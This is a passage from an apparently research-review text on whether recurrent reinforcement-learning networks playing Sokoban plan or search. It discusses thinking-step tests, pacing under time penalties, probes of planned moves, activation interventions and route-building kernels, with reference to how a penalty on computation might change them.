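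The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue unfinished computation. Every layer also receives the current picture of the board and a summary of the whole grid from the previous tick. After the third tick, a small final network turns the result into a move and an estimate of future reward.

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) by model-free reinforcement learning, so the network learned from rewards alone, without a model of the rules or a built-in search procedure. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, compared with 96% for a much larger network without recurrence.

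They chose to define planning by behaviour rather than by a network's inner workings. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) did well on the first two criteria. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, while DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, lost 18.5%. These results make it unlikely that DRC(3,3) had memorised solutions, but flexible rules could also generalise in this way.

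Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1), which stacks nine different layers and runs them once per move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3) with the same training. A ponder cost that counts ticks would be a third as large per move for DRC(9,1), although a signal passes through nine layers in both networks. Such a penalty would not count the computation added by the extra layers, so an experiment that penalizes ticks should keep the number of layers fixed.

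### The thinking-step test

In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and outputs a move, but the game does not execute the move. Each thinking step gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks. Researchers usually insert these steps at the start of a level, before a bad push can make it unsolvable. The thinking-time gain is the resulting rise in the share of levels solved.

Guez and colleagues gave five trained networks up to ten extra thinking steps and tested each on the same 5,000 medium levels. The success rate rose by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out as a grid, did not improve, so recurrent memory alone is not enough to produce a gain. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC networks had learned a strategy that they refine by repeating the same step.

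In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps of play and found a similar gain. Six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, but performance fell slightly with more than 16.

The overall gain is the share of levels that the network newly solved minus the share that it newly failed. With six thinking steps, the network solved 6.87% of all levels after failing them without thinking steps, and failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. Without thinking steps it solved about 77% of levels, so the extra time let it solve 29% of the levels it had failed and made it fail 3% of those it had solved. Some of the new solutions may be luck, since any change to the opening moves can change the rest of the game. If luck produces as many new solutions as new failures,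 it could account for up to a third of the new solutions. A comparison between networks should therefore report both the newly solved and the newly failed levels.

The drop beyond 16 steps may be related to training. The game has no waiting move, so a long run of identical boards is unfamiliar to the network. Taufeeque and colleagues give an example of a level that the network solves with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. On a much larger level from another collection, a modified version of the network succeeded only after 128 steps. A test that uses only one number of thinking steps could miss the gain or measure the network after its performance has started to fall.

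Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels which needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This counts against a simpler explanation of the gain, that the network's memory is empty at the start of a level and needs a few ticks to settle, because the extra ticks should then help with short and long solutions alike. Their DRC(1,1) network also gained from extra time, but the levels it solved after many thinking steps had solutions no longer than those it solved after a few. They take this as a sign that its planning capacity is limited.

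The test does not work on networks without recurrent memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained one of these, a deep ResNet that solved about 59% of medium levels. It computes each move from scratch, so showing it the same board again changes nothing. Its thinking-time gain is therefore always zero, even though probes can decode long plans from its activations. A zero gain does not prove that a network lacks plans or search, because the network may do all of its planning or searching within a single pass.

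### Boxes pushed home too early

Taufeeque and colleagues also recorded when the network put each box on a target. On levels it solved only when given six thinking steps, the network without those steps placed its first box about four steps too early, and much earlier than it did on levels in general. With the thinking steps, it placed the first box later.

In one example, boxes A, B and C have matching targets a, b and c. Without extra time, the network first pushes C one square to the right. It then tries to push A to its target but blocks B's route to b, which makes the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, it pushes A to its target first, which leaves room for B and then C.

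Such errors are more specific to look-ahead than a drop in the overall score is. A network can also fail levels because it misreads walls, takes roundabout routes until it reaches the 120-move limit, or moves erratically. These problems would lower the score, but they would not make the network move a box competently to a target too soon.

The timing is an average over levels chosen because extra time changed the result, so it describes how those failures happened, not how common they are. An early push is not always an error, since on many levels the nearest box can safely be pushed onto a target first. Counting the errors that depend on look-ahead would require using a solver to check that each level was solvable just before the push and unsolvable after it. The count would also have to exclude blunders such as pushing a box into a corner without a target, which a network can learn to avoid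 with a simple rule.

A learned rule such as "do not push a box into a doorway" could also prevent some of the subtler errors. Varying how far away the consequence lies helps distinguish such a rule from look-ahead.

### Corridors of different lengths

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels that vary this distance. Each level has a corridor with one entrance, and a box and a target at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box right beside it, and the player starts next to that box. The player has to push the nearer box out of the way first, because the obvious first move, pushing it onto the entrance target, seals the corridor with the far box still inside.

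Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and tested a DRC(3,3) network with up to five thinking steps. The network needed more time for longer corridors:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(They give the second length as 4 in their results but as 6 in their description of the levels.)

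This pattern is good evidence for look-ahead. It suggests that information about the far end of the corridor affects the first push, and takes longer to arrive from further away. If the network were following a rule about doorways, it should need no more time for a corridor of 14 squares than for one of 2, because the rule would depend only on the squares around the entrance, which look the same in both.

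Bush and colleagues go further and interpret the pattern as behavioural evidence of search, because a search that works back from the end of the corridor would take longer to reach the entrance. But so would any process that passes information from square to square. Each of the three layers can carry a signal one square further per tick, so crossing 14 squares this way takes at least five ticks, and the network runs only three before its first move. The summary of the whole grid travels faster, but it would be hard to tell from a summary alone which boxes lie behind which entrance.

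A later analysis of a DRC(3,3) network makes this explanation more plausible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found weights that extend planned routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, a few squares per tick. A longer route therefore takes more ticks to complete, even if it is the only possible route. They also found that routes can compete, which is more relevant to whether the network searches. The corridor experiment does not test for competition, because it varies how far away a consequence is while leaving the number of alternatives roughly the same.

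The network can also fail on otherwise easy levels when the distances are long. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues built square zig-zag levels in which the player pushes boxes along a winding path of lanes. They replaced the network's output layers so that it could run on boards larger than those in training. It solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

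The network evidently had enough time on these levels. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes stable and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. If a penalised network fails on long corridors, it may no longer search, or it may only pass signals along more slowly or more weakly. Corridors with no box at the far end would be a useful control, because the obvious push is correct however long the corridor is. A network that is merely slower to act near long corridors would delay this push too.

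### Why the gain can shrink without any loss of search

The amount a network gains from extra thinking steps changes during ordinary training, even when the penalty on computation stays the same. This complicates a natural test of a ponder cost, which would be to train matched networks with and without it, give both extra steps, and see whether the penalised network gains less.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how much eight thinking steps improved their network's success rate over the course of training. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Bush and colleagues tested their own network every million steps for the first 50 million and also found that the gain appeared early, along with plans that they could read with probes.

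The network got better at medium levels as its gain from thinking steps on them shrank. Without thinking steps, its success rate on these levels rose from 48% after 100 million training steps to 67% after 500 million and 77% after two billion. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think, and so became less short-sighted by default. For example, it might put off a risky push until its plan is ready, sometimes by walking in circles. A few extra steps at the start would then help little, because the network already takes the time it needs.

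A smaller gain can also be a ceiling effect. Their network solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels without thinking steps, so the steps could add at most 0.7 points there. Dividing the gain by the share of levels a network fails makes comparisons fairer. By this measure, a 5-point gain for a network that solves 75% of levels equals a 2-point gain for one that solves 90%, since each is a fifth of the possible improvement. The adjustment is imperfect because the levels that a better network still fails are probably harder.

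Suppose two matched networks each solve 77% of medium levels without extra time, and six thinking steps raise the unpenalised network's score to 82% and the penalised network's to 78%. Their equal starting scores make a ceiling effect unlikely. The penalised network may gain less because it has replaced search with rules, or because it makes better use of the ticks it already has.

How often the penalised network pushes boxes home too early can help to decide between these possibilities. If it has lost its look-ahead, it should make this error often, even with six thinking steps. If it uses its normal time well, it should make few such errors even without thinking steps. Corridor levels would show how far ahead it can still detect a problem. The network could also avoid these errors by using rules learned for common traps, so the test levels should include traps that were rare or absent in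 training.

The gain from thinking steps may even be larger in networks trained with a penalty, as it was among Sapunov's Sudoku networks. A Sokoban network that learns to stop after one tick could leave a plan half-finished, and thinking steps would let it finish.

### Thinking time and the size of a conventional search

If thinking steps give a network time to search, it might need more of them on levels that take a conventional search program more work. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this with A*, a standard algorithm that finds shortest solutions. A* repeatedly takes the most promising position reached so far and generates the positions that follow from it, which is called expanding a node. It ranks positions by the number of moves made so far plus an estimate of how many remain. The estimate here was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls.

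The number of thinking steps the network needed to solve a level did not correlate with the number of nodes A* expanded, except weakly among the levels that needed the most steps. Partly for this reason, Taufeeque and colleagues state with low confidence that DRC(3,3) does not search, but they add that it might be searching with a different heuristic.

A different heuristic could greatly change how many positions A* explores. The one used here doesn't account for two boxes needing the same target or one box blocking another, so A* may explore thousands of positions that a well-trained network would never explore. A level that requires a long A* search could therefore be easy for a network that searches selectively.

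The network can also work on many squares at once, while A* expands one node at a time. If eight routes of five squares each lead away from a box, a program that visits the squares one by one needs 40 steps, but a network that extends all eight routes by one square per tick needs five ticks. Its running time would then depend on the routes' length and hardly at all on their number. This matches the finding that levels needing more thinking steps have longer solutions, and time would depend on length in this way whether the network compares the routes or follows the first one to reach a target.

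## Sokoban networks charged for waiting

Researchers add thinking steps after training has finished, so the network receives no penalty for them. During training, the network loses points for every step, whether or not it advances the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC(3,3) network nevertheless learned to walk in circles, apparently to gain time for computation. They then trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting. Their experiment varied the penalty for using time, as a test of a ponder cost would, but only for waiting steps.

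### The price of a step

The network loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target, and gains 10 points for finishing the level. A network that solves a four-box level in 30 steps therefore scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points before discounting. If it first walks in a circle for six steps, it scores 10.4.

Unlike a ponder cost, this penalty applies to moves in the game. A network can reduce it by finding a shorter route or by deliberating less, but not by running fewer ticks per move.

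### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues call the circling "pacing". The network returns to an earlier position without touching any box, so it has taken several penalized steps and left the puzzle unchanged. On medium levels they counted 13,702 of these cycles, after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level. Later slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so some cycles began much later. Early pacing makes sense if it gives the network time to plan before the first irreversible push.

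Pacing could also be a flaw that training had not yet removed. Taufeeque and colleagues argue against this by noting that their ResNet, which has no memory, almost never paces, even though it is much worse at Sokoban. This is only weak evidence, because a network without memory faces the same choice again when it returns to an earlier position and can get stuck in a loop. Training therefore put much more pressure on the ResNet than on the DRC to avoid cycles.

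Replacing the cycles with thinking steps is a better test. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to think for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared, compared with about 60% in the smaller DRC(1,1). Later in levels, whenever the network was about to start a cycle, they held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. In 82% of cases, it did not start another cycle immediately after the pause. In most cases, the network evidently needed the extra time rather than the movement.

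Probes show what happens to the network's plan in the meantime. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that predicts which way boxes will later move, and scored it by F1, a measure that combines how many of its predictions are right with how many of the actual moves it finds. They compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes, because plans are usually less complete early in a level. On hard levels the results were:

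| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The network therefore tends to pace when its later moves are hard to predict from its activations, and they become easier to predict while it paces. Bush and colleagues likewise saw plans improve in all three layers of their own network during forced waiting. The faster improvement does not by itself show that pacing helps, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, and the network runs three ticks per step whether it is pacing or pushing a box. Pacing gives the network extra ticks before the next push, and the replacement experiments show more directly that these extra ticks are what matters.

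Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate, which may suggest more than they found. A probe trained to detect whether the network was currently in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always guessing that it was. They conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. It might simply have learned to avoid pushing boxes until its plan is complete, which would make it wander in the meantime.

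The network could behave this way without searching. A commenter on *Pacing outside the box*, the researchers' summary of the work, asked whether the extra time might instead let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. Pacing would give the network time for useful computation in either case, so a network might pace less because it searches less or because it needs less time to recognise features.

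### When waiting pays

Six waiting steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, reduce the total reward by 0.6 points. Finishing earns 10 points, so if we ignore discounting and the rewards for individual boxes, waiting increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 / 10, or six percentage points.

This is more than the average benefit. Six thinking steps raised the trained network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, worth 0.47 in reward by this calculation. Waiting on every level would therefore reduce the reward by about 0.13 per level. The reduction would be larger on the unfiltered levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used for training, because the network fails fewer than 1% of them by the end of training. Under these rewards, training should favour a network that waits only where waiting helps most.

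Economists and computer scientists would call this a value-of-computation problem, in which an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the penalty for thinking longer. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in games that continue, or where a clock runs down, while the agent plans. They trained a small network to choose how long a separate planner should run at each decision. Across Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, Speed Hex and Speed Go, this worked better than any fixed planning time. The planner was a conventional search program that they left unchanged, so when planning was not worth the time, the agent searched less on that decision but kept its ability to search.

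Discounting and the time limit complicate the six-point estimate for Sokoban. The discount is 3% per step, and training ended each attempt after a random limit of between 91 and 120 steps. Suppose a level needs 30 moves and an unsolved level runs for 105 steps. Leaving out the rewards for individual boxes, the discounted totals are roughly:

- 2.0 for solving the level without waiting (4.0 for finishing, minus 2.0 for the steps)
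- 1.1 for solving it after six waiting steps (3.3 minus 2.2)
- −3.2 for failing, with or without the wait, because the attempt lasts until the time limit in both cases

Success is then worth 5.2 points more than failure if the network starts at once, and 4.3 points more if it waits six steps. Waiting raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of success by about a fifth, for example from 20% to 24% or from 50% to 60%. If the chance is already above about 83%, waiting lowers the expected score even if it guarantees success.

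The rewards for individual boxes also encourage the network to hurry, because it can collect them quickly even on levels it won't finish. *Pacing outside the box* suggests that the network's habit of pushing boxes home too early may therefore be "bounded-rational", meaning sensible given the time penalty, since the network solves fewer levels but solves them sooner. So a larger time penalty could increase these errors without removing the network's ability to look ahead, by making it act more often before it has finished doing so.

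Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analysed the same choice mathematically. In their model, a thinking action earns nothing and leaves the world as it is, but changes the agent's internal state and therefore what it does next. If γ is the discount factor, training selects a thinking action only when

γ × (expected reward after thinking) > (expected reward from the best immediate action).

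With Sokoban's γ of 0.97, one free thinking step would have to raise the expected reward by about 3%.

They also prove that an optimal agent in this model never thinks, because it could immediately choose whatever action it would choose after thinking and collect the reward sooner. In their illustration, an agent in a corridor of ten positions starts with two sets of habits, one that leads away from the goal and one that leads towards it, and a thinking action switches between them. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it thinks only when it is far from the goal and otherwise walks directly there, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

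Training gradually stores the right action for each position, so the agent stops working it out at run time and walks directly. This resembles the hypothesis about ponder costs, though in this example discounting is enough to produce the change without a separate penalty for thinking. The agent also has room to store an action for all ten positions, whereas the Sokoban network probably can't store the best move for every position it might face. It has about 1.3 million parameters and trained on 900,000 levels, each with a great many possible positions. Where it can't store the best move, waiting may remain worthwhile however long training lasts.

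### Making it cheaper to stand still

The original network could not stand still, so it could gain time only by moving. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that if it paced in order to compute, it should use a way of waiting with a smaller penalty when one was available. They trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with an additional action that does nothing. A move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three networks trained at each value.

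The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did it. The total number of steps per level spent in cycles, including steps spent standing still, remained roughly constant and if anything fell slightly, so the networks had largely replaced pacing with standing still. Some pacing remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that a small share of cycles may be accidental.

This supports their explanation of pacing, because there would be no particular reason for a network that circled by mistake to circle less when the penalty for standing still was reduced. It also illustrates a problem with penalizing computation. If researchers raised the penalty for standing still above 0.1, a network could return to pacing, which incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step. The network would stand still less but might compute for just as long. A penalty meant to reduce deliberation has to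 cover every action that a network could use to gain time.

More surprisingly, the total amount of delay stayed steady. By the simple calculation, cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 per step lowers the required improvement for a six-step wait from six points to three, so waiting should become worthwhile on more levels. But Taufeeque and colleagues expected the total to stay constant, because every step is still penalized and the network should still finish as quickly as possible. Discounting is another reason to expect little change. In the 30-move example, six waiting steps reduce the value of solving the level by about 0.9 points at the old penalty and 0.6 at the new one. Most of the loss comes from receiving the reward later, which the new penalty does not change. Halving the penalty therefore reduced the full loss from waiting by only about a third, so the steady total is weak evidence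 that delay does not respond to the penalty.

A low penalty for waiting can also make standing still increase the network's reward without any thinking. On a level that the network is going to fail, every move until the time limit carries a penalty of 0.1, and standing still carries only half that at the lowest setting. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their model for a related reason, since an agent could otherwise "think" merely to put off a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues removed much of this idling from their counts by leaving out cycles after the last box had reached a target, because the network circles until the time limit when a level is locked. Some of the standing still before that point could have the same cause.

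The paper describes the networks' performance as similar across penalties, but the share of medium levels solved ranged from 70% to 60%. Its wording suggests that success fell as the penalty for waiting was lowered, although the text does not match either figure to a penalty. The original network solved 67% of these levels after 500 million training steps and 70% after a billion, so about 70% would be expected after 800 million, and 60% is noticeably worse. The ten-point range is also twice the gain from six thinking steps. With only three networks at each penalty, some of it may be chance. If a lower penalty did reduce success, the networks may have learned to stand still when they should have acted, and more waiting would then be a poor measure of better planning.

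### The ticks that remained free

All the networks ran exactly three ticks per step, whatever the penalty for waiting. In the 30-move example, a network that waits for six steps runs 108 ticks, of which only 18 come from waiting. If a high penalty stopped it from waiting, it would still run the other 90 ticks while making the moves needed to solve the level. It could compare plans during any of these ticks, especially while walking between boxes, when it has not yet committed to a push.

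A ponder cost would also penalize those 90 ticks, and the network would need a way to run fewer of them. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents that divided a similar amount of computation per step between depth and parallel processing. Agents with memory did better than agents without it in every configuration, and more computation per step kept helping at every depth tested. A Sokoban network penalized for ticks could therefore probably move some of its work into computation within each tick, which the penalty wouldn't count.

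The retraining experiment also did the opposite of adding a ponder cost, which would raise the penalty for taking time to compute. The original network could already gain time at a penalty of 0.1 per step, and the new action let it do so for 0.1 or less. Researchers could test a higher penalty in the same game by penalizing every step, including moves, by 0.2 or 0.4 and leaving the reward for finishing unchanged. That would discourage long routes as well as long deliberation, so they would have to compare levels whose shortest solutions are equally long.

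For the retrained networks, Taufeeque and colleagues report only the number of steps spent waiting or in cycles and the number of levels solved. They do not report probing these networks or changing their activations. These counts are not enough to determine whether networks trained with different penalties formed equally long plans, or whether any of them compared plans. A network that stands still for six steps might be building the same plan as one that paces for six steps, which is plausible given the matching behaviour after forced pauses in the original network.

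## Plans read from inside Sokoban networks

The behaviour of DRC networks does not show whether they compare plans or only extend one plan until it is complete, so Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues examined the activations of such networks during play. Both groups found that the networks represent their future moves, and that changing this representation changes what the networks do. The groups disagree about whether the networks find these plans by search. If they do not, a ponder cost would have no search to reduce.

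### Reading a planned push from one square

Bush and colleagues probed 32 numbers per square in each layer of their DRC network. Their probe uses these numbers to predict which way the player will next push a box off that square. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.

The correct label for a square depends on what the network does later, so Bush and colleagues let it finish each level and then labelled every earlier moment. If the player pushes a box right from a certain square on move 12, that square is labelled "right" from the start of the level until move 12. The label then changes to "never", unless the player later pushes another box off the same square. A second probe predicts the direction in which the player will next step onto a square.

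Each probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of its five answers. It multiplies the activations by each answer's weights, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. Running the box probe on every square gives a map of arrows. These usually form routes from boxes to targets, although some maps have missing or wrong arrows.

The player never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead of accuracy, averaging the F1 scores of the five answers. If "never" is correct for 90% of squares, always answering "never" achieves 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only about 0.19.

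Even a good F1 score needs a baseline, because a probe may learn some answers from the board alone. For example, the agent can never push a box off a wall square. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. The probes on the network's activations did far better, so the network had computed something about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

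Giving both kinds of probe the eight neighbouring squares as well helped the raw-board probe a lot but hardly helped the probe on the activations. This suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square's own position.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard levels, using 192 numbers per square from all three layers. Their box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

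### Plans that improve with extra ticks

To see how a plan develops, Bush and colleagues held their network still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels. This gave it 15 extra ticks, and they applied the probes after each one. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own network, where the decoded plans also grew longer.

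Both groups describe this as the network refining its plan. The F1 score measures how closely the decoded plan matches the moves the network eventually makes, whether or not those moves are correct, so a network that formed a bad plan and followed it would also score well. The rise in F1 shows that the plan gets closer to the network's later behaviour. The accompanying rise in success rates suggests that the plans also get better.

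On the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues could see how a plan changed. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the decoded plan at first had the player push the nearer box onto the entrance target, which would have sealed the corridor. During the thinking steps, a route for the player grew backwards from the far box. When this route reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearer box out of the way.

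Bush and colleagues also compared the quality of their probes with the gain from thinking time. They trained new probes for each copy of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, because the labels depend on how that copy plays. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies whose probes had higher F1 scores gained more from the extra time, and the correlation was strong.

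This fits the idea that the network uses extra time to improve its plan. But many abilities improve early in training, and any two of them will correlate across copies of the same network. The comparison also covers only the first fifth of training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the gain on medium levels later shrank as the network improved. The correlation may therefore not hold between two fully trained networks when one was trained with a ponder cost.

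### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place. The routes took the player to the boxes in one set of levels and a box to its target in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without interference, the network took the short route.

The probe's weights for an answer form a vector in activation space, and adding them to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to give that answer there. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

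They needed a baseline here too, because any large change to the activations might divert the network. They repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size:

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
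| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than the random ones, except for box routes in layer 1, where the difference was smaller. The results for random weights also varied widely. For the player's route in layer 3, their standard deviation across five sets of weights was 38 percentage points, so some random changes must have diverted the network often. The 56.2% in layer 1 is weaker evidence than it would seem without this baseline.

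In a further experiment on 200 levels similar to the corridor levels, the network solved none without thinking steps but most with enough of them. Bush and colleagues then gave it no thinking steps, but added the probe weights for the player stepping onto the entrance target. At suitable strengths, this let the network solve levels it otherwise failed. The intervention supplied the information that the backward-growing route would have brought to the entrance, so it is good evidence that this information changes the first push. This shows look-ahead, but a network could use the information this way without comparing several plans.

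### A readable plan that hardly affects the next move

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary hard levels, one move at a time. They made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's total for a chosen direction to a set value. If *h* is the list of activations, *p* the probe's weights for that direction and α the set value, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *p*·*h*) / ‖*p*‖²,

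where *p*·*h* is the probe's total and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and the weights are *p* = (1, 2). The total is 2 + 2 = 4. To raise it to 9, the formula adds 5/5 = 1 times the weights, which gives *h*′ = (3, 3) and a total of 3 + 6 = 9. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the totals for the other directions to zero.

The average causal effect is the share of such changes that made the network act accordingly. For the best-case effect, a test is a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without pushing a box into an obvious dead end.

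| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Probes could read the player's direction fairly easily, but changing the network's representation of it rarely changed what the player did. The next box was even easier to read, and changing its representation had even less effect. This is plausibly because the plan for the boxes largely determines both. If a box has to go right, the player has to stand to its left, so a probe can read where the player will walk even if the box plan determines the player's moves.

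Taufeeque and colleagues attribute many of the box probe's failures to the network's resistance to bad moves. The network tended not to push a box against a wall if the rest of its plan required moving the box away from that wall. They introduced the best-case measure to allow for this, but the measure also gives each intervention three chances. If three independent attempts each had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases, so the rise to 82.5% is not in itself evidence for their explanation.

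A low causal effect doesn't prove that a network ignores the information. Bush and colleagues redirected the player in at least 90% of their levels. Their levels all required the player to walk some distance before reaching the boxes, and the intervention continued throughout the walk. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the player's plan more directly, without a probe, and raised the best-case effect from 20.7% to 53.2%. They point out that this part of the plan matters only when the player is not pushing a box, and that their earlier probes had also relied on activations that merely correlated with the plan.

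These results make it harder to compare penalised and unpenalised networks. If intervening with the probes had less effect in the penalised network, that network might be using its plan less, or it might be storing the plan in a form that the intervention changes less cleanly.

### How the weights build a route

The improved intervention came from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues examined the same trained network as in 2024. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for every square, so the network's three layers have 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and found that 59, which they call path channels, store planned moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from there. Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves and others represent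 later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that start from the same square at different times.

To test the labels, they erased the memory of the path channels at each step, so the network had to recompute their values from the current board and the other channels. The success rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the information the network needs to keep from one step to the next.

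The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and a target is in column 7. To solve this, the player must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In a simplified version of the process:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture activate the "box right" channel next to the key objects, at columns 2 and 6.
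2. A forward kernel extends the route from column 2 to column 3, while a backward kernel extends it from column 6 to column 5.
3. The two parts meet at column 4. Negative signals from the target and any walls stop the route from running on past them.

Other kernels make the route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend the route straight ahead, so the route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

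When a route hits a wall, the path channel becomes negative there, and the same kernels that extended the route carry the negative value back along it. This pruning weakens or deletes the route, and another can take its place. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20×20 level, where a route growing backwards from the target came to a fork. It first went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value spread back to the fork, and the route continued along the other branch until it met the part growing from the box.

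They then forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan ran through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, they looked for moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive kept the planned move active in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They expected the figure to be lower in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

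One of these functions is to choose between routes. If two routes leave the same box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but only one remained after a step or two. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

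They also found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, and mutual suppression in most of them. All of these networks had the same architecture and played the same game.

### The case for search

Bush and colleagues conclude that their network uses something like parallelized bidirectional search. A conventional bidirectional search explores forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The network's version is parallelized because it can extend several routes in the same tick.

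Bush and colleagues' main evidence that the network evaluates its plans is how the decoded plans change. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. After a few ticks, the plan sent the first box by a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. They give five examples of each kind of change, all on levels they built to make the plans easy to see. The examples show that such revisions happen, but not how often they happen on ordinary levels.

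Taufeeque and colleagues also saw their network revise plans, but in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. They counted a network as searching only if it selected the plan with the highest value, and they had not found multiple plans represented at the same time or a mechanism for comparing the values of plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for such values with another probe, trained to predict the network's own estimate of its future reward from the activations. With the whole board as input, the probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation. With one square at a time, it explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and they saw no sign that the values belonged to different plans. They suspect that the whole-board probe indirectly counted the squares the player was going to step on, which nearly determines the reward. Their other negative evidence was that thinking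 time did not correspond to the amount of work an A* search does.

The circuits that Taufeeque and colleagues described in 2025 weaken this denial considerably, because they come from the same network. Two routes for one box can be active together, and a known mechanism selects between them. If routes compete by activation strength, a probe for expected reward could miss the competition entirely, which would help explain why the value probe failed.

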